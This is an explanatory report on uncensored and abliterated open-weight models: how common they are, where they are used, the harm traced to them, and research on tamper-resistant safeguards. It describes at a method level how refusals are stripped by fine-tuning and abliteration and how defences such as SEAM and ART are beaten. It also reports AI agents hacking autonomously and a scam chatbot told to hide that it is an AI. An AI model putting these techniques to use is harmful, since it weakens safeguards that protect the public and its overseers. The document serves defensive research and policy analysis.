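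If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies remain. The site can't find compressed copies by matching hashes, because compression changes the hash. Suppose a model exists in ten versions and a site has a 90% chance of finding and deleting each one. The chance of deleting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so at least one version survives 65% of the time. Someone can make new copies from a single surviving version, and no site can delete files that people have already saved on their own computers.

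Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the rest averaged just under two. Deleting a model may therefore work quite well if it is obscure, but probably won't if it is popular, and most people use the popular ones.

Copying modified models is also more concentrated in a few accounts than making them. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, whereas 61% of makers published only one model. One of those three accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Garcia and colleagues write that its models persist in other people's copies but don't say how many, so it is hard to tell how much the supply shrank.

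### An earlier count by a different method

In August 2025, Zilong Lin and colleagues reported in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that they had found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. They traced where models came from instead of relying on what each model's page said about safety. If a page doesn't mention refusals but lists an uncensored parent model and a harmful dataset, the new model is probably uncensored too.

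The team collected 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets and linked each one to what it was built from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, then trained a neural network to classify the others using their descriptions and links. The network correctly classified about 99% of the labelled models held back for testing.

The researchers also sent 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The uncensored models answered without a stock refusal phrase 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the censored ones. The researchers say this confirmed that all 84 models sampled from the uncensored group were uncensored. That is only loosely true, because those models still refused almost a third of the requests on average.

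The two studies' totals, 11,598 and 12,360, are close mostly by coincidence. Lin and colleagues included models going back to 2022 and models that had never been trained to refuse. Garcia and colleagues started in 2024, looked for deliberate removal of refusals, and included datasets. The difference between the totals therefore doesn't measure growth. Stokel-Walker gives a lower figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, but that counts only models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic.

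Compressed copies made up most of the supply in both studies, accounting for 75% of the models in the 2025 study and 66% of the repositories in the 2026 one. Lin and colleagues also found a third of their models on at least one of five other hosting sites, so removing them all from Hugging Face would still have left many available.

### Repositories, downloads and users

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that people had downloaded one uncensored model, Mistral 7B, more than 19 million times. Mistral 7B is a base model in the form its developer released. It counts as uncensored because it never had refusal training, not because anyone had tampered with it.

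This problem affects the total download count, which is about 179 million based on the average of 15,461 downloads per model. Seven models that Mistral and the research group EleutherAI released themselves account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total. The average is also far from typical, since only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

Download counts don't show how many people use a model. They can overstate the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times, automated systems often fetch a fresh copy whenever they start, and some people never run the model they download. They can also understate it, because one download can supply a website with thousands of customers. Garcia and colleagues report no download or user numbers, so their study shows how much is available but not how many people download or use it.

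Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five doctored models with 2,428 downloads in total. The report's title says that they "Reached 2400+ Victims". The number of infected computers could be much lower, because a download would infect a computer only if someone ran the model and then the model or the user carried out the hidden command. Some of the downloads may also have come from automated scanners.

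### Applications that use uncensored models

Software built on a model is better evidence that people use it than an upload is. Garcia and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. They classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes.

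The earlier study found a much lower share, 6%. Two security professionals reviewed the GitHub projects that Lin and colleagues had found, identified 229 applications and judged 14 of them malicious. All 14 offered sexual role-play or storytelling, or other role-play such as imitating Hitler. The later study's higher share may reflect a real increase in hacking tools, but that study also used a broader definition and relied on a language model's judgement, which nobody checked. Its 25% figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

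The abstract of *Consiglieres in the Shadow* refers to hundreds of malicious applications, but the paper's detailed results list 57 (43 websites and 14 GitHub projects). Most of these offered sexual role-play, which can be lawful fiction between an adult and a chatbot. Ten of the websites offered help with hacking or malicious code.

Few of the GitHub projects seem to have attracted much interest. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (bookmarks added by GitHub users) in total, or about seven each. People created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before Heretic appeared and coincided with the growth of Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions. Convenience may therefore have done more to spread these models than the number of models available.

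Legitimate businesses also get modified models from the same sources. Venice, the commercial service mentioned earlier, paid a well-known maker to produce an uncensored model. Other people then published 73 copies of it, and 77 GitHub projects, including at least one clone of WormGPT, use either that model or Venice's API.

Lin and colleagues also looked for uncensored models on three underground forums. They gathered 16,106 listings and, after filtering and reading them, kept 32 about such models. Twenty promoted applications, mostly for sexual role-play, hacking or malicious code. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for services such as WormGPT. These numbers don't measure how common uncensored models are on the forums, because the researchers searched for models by name and many sellers hide which model they use.

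### Harm traced to altered models

To attribute harm to an altered model, an investigator must show that the harm occurred, that a model contributed to it, and that someone had altered that model. Ideally, the investigator also has evidence that an ordinary model would have refused. The cases below meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Harm | Case | What someone had altered | What the evidence establishes |
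|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Spanish-speaking criminal attacking apps on Telegram (Talos) | A model, made uncensored before he used it | He copied a database covering more than 1,300 users |
| Fraud | Russian-speaking criminal building a scam chatbot (Talos) | An assistant's standing instructions | He built the chatbot; the account doesn't cover victims' losses |
| Malware | Five doctored uploads (Düzgün) | Chat templates or the model files | 2,428 downloads, not 2,428 infections |
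| Child sexual abuse text | Role-play service running uncensored models (Lin and colleagues) | Models, made uncensored by others | Some users sought such text; which model answered is unclear |

**Intrusion.** The first of these cases is the strongest because the logs show an ordinary model refusing before the criminal switched to an uncensored one. Talos reports that he probed the apps with the uncensored model's help until he had a reliable method, then let an AI agent work through a list of targets by itself. Besides the users' details, the stolen database held several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. The agent also obtained the secret token that controlled the app's Telegram bot, cheated to reach the top of a game's leaderboard and prepared a withdrawal. It is unclear whether he received the money.

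Even here, the uncensored model may not have been essential, since most people in the Talos research got ordinary models to help. The operators of one hacking toolkit, Hephaestus, divided each campaign among more than a dozen AI agents so that no single request looked like an attack. They broke into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign of a model refusing requests.

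Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker altered a model. In *Countering AI with AI*, Chen (2026) analysed 6,360 files that a Chinese-speaking hacking group had left on an open server. At least 209 showed strong signs that AI had helped write them, but such signs don't show whether the model's refusals were intact. The files covered more than 650,000 potential targets. Chen found much less evidence of successful break-ins, so a count of targets would greatly exaggerate the harm.

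Criminals can also hijack a model that somebody else is running. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. This does not involve tuning, but it could mislead investigators because the records would point to the model's owner.

**Fraud.** The Russian-speaking criminal, who had altered only his assistant's instructions, built a chatbot to cheat people out of money, mainly cryptocurrency, and told it never to admit to being an AI. Saxe expects fine-tuned open-weight models to run "pig-butchering" scams, in which a fraudster befriends a victim over weeks or months before taking their money. Such a model could write convincingly in the victim's idiom with little human supervision. This is a forecast, not a report of an actual case,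 but it is plausible because the scams require fluent conversation more than rare expertise.

**Malware.** Altered models can carry malware, as the doctored uploads did, or help someone write it. Garcia and colleagues found nine GitHub projects devoted to generating malware with uncensored models, but linking any of them to an infected computer would take further evidence. Ordinary models can also do damage before their refusals take effect. In one Talos case, a user who already seemed to control almost 2,000 Android televisions got a model to write basic software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object only when he revealed more of his plans.

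**Sexual abuse material.** Lin and colleagues identified two uncensored models behind an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users by reading users' discussions. The service had renamed the models, which hid their origin. Journalists had earlier reported that data hacked from the service included prompts describing child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and had begun removing them, but some users looked for ways around the ban. Customers on the more expensive plans could also choose GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1, so an uncensored model may not have answered any given harmful prompt.

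Police and prosecutors can seize computers, so they can learn things that outside researchers can't. But to convict someone of fraud or hacking, a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did and seldom needs to prove which model the defendant used. A criminal can therefore use an altered model without anyone recording it.

### Do modified models add to the danger?

The dispute over open-weight models is mostly about marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could do without them. Suppose a criminal does $100,000 of damage with an uncensored model. If he would otherwise have had a 60% chance of persuading an ordinary model to help him do the same damage, the expected damage without the uncensored model is $60,000, so the expected marginal harm is $40,000. Such estimates are difficult because investigators can't observe what he would have done without the modified model.

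On 6 October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that people had exaggerated the danger. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made Claude Mythos Preview alarming, and that anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, but there was little public evidence that much had changed (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He added that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk. He was answering warnings from people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

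According to Blanco, Lambert also argues that most existing attacks are publicly attributed to closed models, not open ones. The AI-driven attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models carried out the attack, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 helped the defenders.

By contrast, Fasano and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do, although they accept that the model can also help defenders.

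The usual reply to Lambert is that nobody should expect much public evidence yet, because providers have no logs of models that criminals run on their own machines. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with hosted models and 1,000 with local ones, and investigators identify the model in 10% of the hosted cases and 1% of the local ones. The public record would then contain 100 hosted cases and ten local ones. A record dominated by closed models is therefore weak evidence that criminals prefer them.

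Tracing harm to a modified model also takes time, so a month without reported harm after a release doesn't show that the release was harmless. Talos first reported on the hacking group in Chen's study in August 2026 but didn't publish its reconstruction of the group's operations until December, even though the group had left its server open.

A hospital knows when its computers stop working, even if no logs show which model the attacker used. If GLM-5.3 had caused a wave of attacks on an unprecedented scale, victims and the firms that help them recover would have noticed before anyone identified the model. The lack of such a wave by early October is evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but not against a steady increase in smaller crimes.

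Lambert's claim about an April leak is weaker than his claim about GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues report that between April and the release of GLM-5.3, defenders with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Software makers had months to repair some of these flaws before attackers had GLM-5.3, so the calm in September doesn't show that an April leak would have passed calmly too.

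Later in October, companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. In his second post, on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and conceded that he should have defined "fine" more exactly. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because defenders also search for flaws and can repair the ones that are disclosed. They would count against Lambert only if successful attacks also increased and investigators connected that increase to open-weight models.

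He also cites an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors who used Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, which supports his view that an exploit is only one step in an attack. But the experiment also shows that an attacker can now use an open model to complete a difficult step.

Another argument for a low marginal risk is that attackers will soon get the same ability anyway. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them. If so, holding back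 one model only delays attackers. But a delay can be valuable when defenders use it. The argument also assumes that criminals can use closed models instead, so it is much weaker where those models' safeguards work.

Saxe called GLM-5.2 a security emergency, and ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* reports that he expects governments to train open-weight models further and turn them into weapons. But he also thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. These views are compatible because the balance may change once a well-funded state starts tuning these models seriously.

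Both sides could make their claims testable. Lambert would be wrong if open-weight models led to damage on a new scale, such as repeated failures of power or water supplies. The strongest evidence against him would be abliterated models found on attackers' machines, along with logs of hosted models refusing the same work. A rise in attacks soon after each major open-weight release would be weaker evidence, because closed models improve over the same months.

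Those who expect serious harm would be wrong if, after a year or two, seized computers and exposed servers still rarely contained modified models, and losses grew no faster after the strongest models were released than before. Seized computers are the most important evidence because they reveal local models as readily as hosted ones, while providers' logs never show local models. Those who expect harm also need to name a date by which the evidence should have appeared, because otherwise they could explain any quiet period by saying that the attacks are still hidden.

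## Can open-weight models be made resistant to retuning?

Developers can make an open-weight model harder to retune, but tests published in 2026 showed that most methods of protecting its refusals fail once an attacker trains for longer or tries a different attack. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to work better, at least for biology, though an attacker can still add some of the missing knowledge.

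Developers are at a disadvantage because they have to move first. They choose a defence and release the weights, which they can't recall. The attacker then examines the model and chooses the data, method and length of training. As *A Few Steps Further* points out, a developer can't win by training for longer, because the attacker sets a budget afterwards and can always raise it.

### What a defence costs the attacker

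Tamper resistance is the effort an attacker who has a model's weights needs to undo its safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A defence can therefore only increase the effort required.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new defence raises the cost of removing a model's refusals from $1 to $100. A hundredfold increase would be an impressive research result, but the attack would still be cheap. Only one person has to pay for it, and if that person uploads the altered model and 1,000 others download it, the cost comes to ten cents per download.

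The same hundredfold increase matters more for a large model. Anthropic spent about $4,400 in chip time removing GLM-5.3's refusals. Multiplying that by a hundred would raise the cost to $440,000, which a state could afford but most fraudsters couldn't.

Published defences are a long way from that. Their developers often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of updates of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred. Even thousands of updates may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting harmful training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how big, and tuning by reward can remove refusals without any harmful example answers.

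### Training against simulated attacks

One way to make refusals last is to attack the model repeatedly while training it. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the best-known version, TAR, in August 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a limited number of updates (64 in the official version).
2. The software measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
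3. It adjusts the original model's weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would prefer refusals.
4. It also trains the original on ordinary text, so that the model stays useful.
5. It repeats the process with a new simulated attack.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is:

total loss = average harm after the simulated attacks + λ × loss on ordinary text

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much ordinary usefulness counts. If λ is too low, the model resists attacks but becomes worse at everything else.

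Other defences imitate an attack in simpler ways. Vaccine disturbs the model's activations while training it to refuse. Booster simulates a single harmful update and penalises the model if that update makes harmful answers much more likely.

All these methods prepare a model for a limited attack. Suppose refusals hold as long as the weights stay within a distance of 10 units from their released values. An attack that moves the weights 0.1 units per update, always in the same direction, would leave refusals intact after 64 updates but could remove them after more than 100. The developer can increase the safe distance by simulating longer attacks, which makes training more expensive, and the attacker can respond by running more updates.

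### Models that lose their general ability

Another approach lets harmful training succeed but makes it ruin the model. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful loss and the ordinary loss point in opposite directions. An update that makes harmful answers more likely then makes ordinary answers worse.

An invented model with only two weights shows how. Suppose the slope of its harmful loss is (3, 1) and the slope of its ordinary loss is (−2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, one harmful update has these approximate effects:

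change in harmful loss = −0.1 × (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) = −1.0

change in ordinary loss = −0.1 × (3 × −2 + 1 × 1) = +0.5

The attacker makes progress, but the model gets worse at ordinary work. The attacker can escape this trap by training on harmful and ordinary examples together. The update then follows the sum of the two slopes, (1, 2). The harmful loss falls by 0.5, half as fast as before, but the ordinary loss doesn't change, so the model keeps its ability.

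*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach using only training data. The researchers collected about 8,000 harmful requests and paired each with a well-written answer to an unrelated question. A request for help with bullying might get a few lines about a novelist. They used a program to check that the answers were unrelated, then fine-tuned the model on the pairs. Any later harmful fine-tuning has to make those good answers less likely, which the researchers hope will make the model worse at giving good answers in general.

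This worked in the developers' own tests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, an ordinary Llama 2 7B Chat gave answers rated most harmful to 80% of test requests, while the protected version gave none. Malicious tuning also cut the protected model's score on the MMLU exam from 47% to 29%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations raised the score slightly, so honest customers would not see this loss.

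Chen and colleagues don't compare these exam scores with those of an unprotected model after the same attack, so it isn't certain how much of the damage came from the defence. The defence probably caused most of it, because Yang and colleagues had found that harmful fine-tuning lowered ordinary models' scores by at most 1 percentage point on average. But the scores come from one kind of attack, and the attacker didn't look for training settings that would avoid the damage.

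The protected model also gives strange answers, because it changes the subject when it should refuse. The researchers made a second version that says it is refusing before it gives the unrelated answer.

### What happens if the attacker keeps going?

In older research on fooling image classifiers and similar systems, Carlini and colleagues advised testers to check whether an attack improves when they double the number of steps, since almost any attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. *A Few Steps Further* applies this advice to fine-tuning.

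The researchers applied six defences, including Vaccine, Booster and SDD, to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes. They did this at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness by the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new requests, and general ability by four standard tests.

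In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest rise was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for an unprotected one. In most runs, harmfulness climbed over the same stretch of training as it did without a defence, so many of the defences barely delayed the attack.

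The results varied more than the headline suggests. These four runs used the highest learning rate:

| Model | Defence | Harmfulness | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Vaccine | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr 7B | CTRAP | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3 8B | VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr 7B | VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

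VAA trains refusals while the software makes small changes to the weights. CTRAP is another self-degrading defence. The attack on Qwen3 with VAA largely failed because the model ended up doing about as well on the general tests as someone guessing. The attack on Zephyr with VAA also failed, but VAA had already greatly reduced the model's general ability. An unprotected Zephyr scored 0.664 on general ability before any attack. Few developers would want to release a model that had lost so much ability.

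The researchers ran each combination once, with one set of harmful data, and didn't test TAR or SEAM. They stopped after three passes, so they can't say whether VAA would have protected Zephyr for longer.

### TamperBench: the same tests for every defence

Attackers can change more than the length of training. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models and defences on common terms. It includes nine attacks, two of which use harmless data to imitate accidents. For each attack on each model, the researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their 10% limit on lost general ability.

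They tested 21 models this way, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had published with built-in defences. All 21 reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests phrased as jailbreaks, was the most damaging attack on 14 of them. In a smaller experiment, a larger model was no more resistant. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

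TAR did best of the five ready-made defences, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore reflect a general loss of knowledge.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-weight models:

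- Booster, SDD and two others left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected level on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B.
- TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.
- CTRL, which edits the training data, and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%. Attacks still brought the average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

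An attacker who searched through 40 combinations of settings could find one that made a model protected by SDD harmful and left its general ability nearly intact. SDD is supposed to prevent this by making a harmful model useless.

The defences did better against a weak attack of at most 64 updates, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. With its settings adjusted for this attack, Booster reduced the attacked Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This attack resembles an accident, or a customer slipping a few harmful examples into a fine-tuning service's data, and such defences may be worth using in those cases. But someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to keep to these limits, and against the full-strength attack every version's harmfulness score was at least 0.82.

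The researchers used each defence's default settings in the main comparison, so a developer who tuned those settings carefully might get somewhat better results. Except in the experiment on model size, the models had at most 8 billion weights.

### Abliteration against defences built for fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM are meant to protect a model against further training, but abliteration edits the weights without training. Kuo and colleagues tried abliteration on Llama 3.1 8B with and without the two defences. The table gives the attack success rate after weight editing.

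| Set of harmful requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 85% | 73% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 97% | 96% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 97% | 93% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. This makes sense, because SEAM only takes effect when someone tunes the model using the gradient of the harmful loss, which abliteration never computes.

TAR looks much better here, but the result is shaky. Abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time in another experiment in the same paper, which used the same model and the BeaverTails requests. TAR also cut the model's MMLU score from 68% to 47%.

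The rates in the table also overstate the attacker's success, because they count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions answered it. When the researchers chose a single version using separate requests, it succeeded against SEAM 84% of the time on AdvBench and 58% on BeaverTails, but only 8% on HarmBench. Choosing five versions raised the HarmBench figure to 90%, so the attacker needs to switch between a few models, which adds little work.

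### The defenders' replies

Kuo and colleagues responded with Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which simulates the new attack during training. At each step, the software computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it most increases the probability of harmful answers. It makes that edit to a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that harmful answers would be less likely after the same edit.

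ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% on a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Against abliteration and prefilling together, ART cut the success rate from 96% to 67%. The researchers then combined ART with other defences on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Fine-tuning succeeded | Abliteration succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 77% | 99% |
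| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 74% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

ART alone did not protect against fine-tuning, and adding SEAM to it made abliteration easier. TAR and ART together gave the best overall protection, but an attacker using abliteration would still succeed with about two requests in three. Like the defences it is meant to complement, ART was tested on the same kind of attack it trains the model to resist, in this case edits that remove one direction from one layer. An attacker who knows about ART could remove several directions at once.

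Others have tried to make the simulated attacks much stronger. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced a method called PATCHER in June. TAR runs a new attack for every adjustment of the model, so long simulated attacks are very expensive. PATCHER runs one attack of 300 updates and records how far it moved each weight. It adds this list of changes, δ, to the model's weights during the next 1,000 training updates, and then runs a new attack. The quantity it reduces is:

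loss = ½ × loss on safe answers with δ added + ½ × loss on safe answers without δ

The researchers tested PATCHER mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Their standard attack updated all the weights 2,000 times, using 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | After ordinary safety training | After PATCHER |
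|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 21% |
| Higher learning rate | 80% | 64% |
| LoRA adapter, higher learning rate | 68% | 61% |
| Training first on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 47% | 45% |

PATCHER helped a great deal against the attack simulated during training, but much less against the others. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, cutting the success rate of the automated prompt attack GCG from 54% to 15%. The extra training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. Running the simulated attacks in parallel cut this to 1.55 times but needed more than twice the memory.

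The size of the gain depends on which model judges the answers. The main results used Qwen3-Max as the judge. With four other models as judges, the standard attack's average success rate ranged from 14% to 22% after ordinary safety training and from 10% to 17% after PATCHER. PATCHER still had the lowest rate with every judge, but it cut harmful answers by about a quarter instead of more than half. In the same comparison, Vaccine and Booster did worse than ordinary safety training, which suggests that some specialised defences may not be worth the effort.

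PATCHER also reduced the success of the standard attack on Llama 3 8B, from 91% to 56% on one set of requests. The study includes no larger model and no test of abliteration. The tests of ART also included no model with more than 8 billion weights, so neither study shows how well its defence would protect a leading open-weight model.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes that the attacker can't change all of a model's weights. The provider releases most of them but freezes, encrypts or otherwise protects a small part that matters for safety. The study leaves out attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain that part, on the grounds that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be right, but a determined attacker would try those things first.

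Keeping a model encrypted while it runs is also far from practical. Casper and colleagues report that existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, thousands of times as many.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All these defences leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop people from reaching it. Developers have also tried to erase such knowledge after pre-training, a process called unlearning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In some cases, researchers brought it back by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

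A developer can instead keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Before pre-training, software scans the training text and removes documents on a dangerous subject, such as the biology most relevant to weapons. If someone later removes the model's refusals, it can provide little information on that subject unless the attacker first trains it on the missing material.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025) tested filtering dangerous documents out of training data. According to Casper and colleagues, a group that includes O'Brien, filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of topics related to biological threats. It took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filter also removed many harmless documents, because the researchers accepted some mistakes to make sure they caught the dangerous ones.

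The filtered models withstood thousands of fine-tuning updates meant to teach them the missing material. Other defences survive only several hundred updates under outside testing, though the figure for filtering comes from its developers. Filtering may last longer because an attacker has to supply the facts the model lacks, whereas removing refusals takes only a small change that affects many answers at once.

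Attackers can supply the knowledge that filtering removed in several ways. The easiest is to put a textbook or scientific paper into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could answer questions about biological threats well when the prompt contained the answer. A model with a search tool could look for such texts itself. An attacker can also fine-tune the model for longer on specialist text, or fine-tune it on a stronger model's answers to harmless questions, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did for chemistry.

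All of these take some knowledge of the subject. A novice may not know which papers matter or notice when one is wrong. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without background knowledge might also be worse at searching, as people are in unfamiliar fields, but they know of no test of this on large models. Filtering therefore probably hinders novices much more than it hinders trained biologists.

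Filtering training data doesn't always work. OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-OSS, but Wallace and colleagues found signs that this made little difference to what the model knew about biology. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may explain why this result conflicts with that of *Deep Ignorance*. Developers seldom publish how much text they removed, so this explanation is hard to check.

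Whether filtering works also seems to depend on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering a whole scientific field out of the training data can produce a lasting safeguard, while filtering out narrow topics or a general tendency such as rudeness does not. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. GLM-5.3's progress suggests it would be difficult, because skill at hacking seems to grow with skill at programming. A developer couldn't leave programming out of a general assistant, whereas most customers wouldn't notice if much of virology were missing.

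## What can developers, hosting sites and governments do if safeguards can be removed?

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model just before publishing it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-OSS 120B in the same way, because people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites and governments can act later, but by then people already have copies.

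### Testing a tuned copy before release

The most informative way to test an open-weight model is to remove a copy's refusals and train it to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS. Casper and colleagues, whose evidence comes mostly from 2025, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

A test at this stage can prevent a dangerous release, because the developer can still hold the weights back or sell access through an API instead. It works best if someone decides beforehand which results would rule out publication. Otherwise, a company that has already paid to train the model will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Outsiders can run the tests too. The British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 before its weights were public, but Moonshot decided whether to publish them.

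Even a good test gives only a minimum estimate of the danger, because testers have weeks, while attackers can keep the weights for years and use methods invented in the meantime. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few examples and letting a model reason for longer have taken some models well beyond their advertised abilities. They also found no set of tests that covers every way to alter a model, such as merging it with another or deleting some of its weights. Without a common standard, a developer could add superficial safeguards that pass the tests it expects.

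### Delaying the weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks, while selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

A delay gives the developer time to strengthen the safeguards, but in this case Fasano and colleagues still got past them with simple techniques.

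A delay also gives defenders time to repair flaws, and this benefit lasts after the weights are public. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, according to Axios. Someone has to repair each one. Suppose defenders repair 10% of the remaining flaws every week:

share still unrepaired = 0.9 ^ (number of weeks)

With these invented numbers, 81% of the flaws remain after two weeks and 12% after 20 weeks. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April, roughly 20 weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. That head start would have let defenders repair far more flaws than Z.ai's two weeks, although some flaws take longer to repair than others and many organisations install repairs late.

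Before publishing a model's weights, developers can learn how people misuse it. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing the model in stages, for example first to a small group of testers or through a fine-tuning service. They argue that the developer shouldn't filter customers' training data at this stage, so that it can see realistic misuse while it can still change its plans. But a criminal who knows that the weights will be published can wait for them.

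A developer could also keep some of a model's layers on its own servers and publish the rest. The user's computer then has to exchange data with the developer's for every token, which slows the model down. In research on small models, attackers have easily reconstructed small hidden portions. How well the method would work on a large model is unknown.

### Limiting the strongest models to vetted users

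Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public with cybersecurity safeguards and offers a version without them, Mythos 5, only to organisations it has vetted. It can decide who uses each version because both run on servers it controls. OpenAI has also limited its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted defenders since early 2026, as its president explains in a blog post (Brockman, *The Defender's Window*).

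Z.ai similarly promised that only verified users would get GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai can't enforce that rule after releasing weights that contain those functions, and it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* therefore contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

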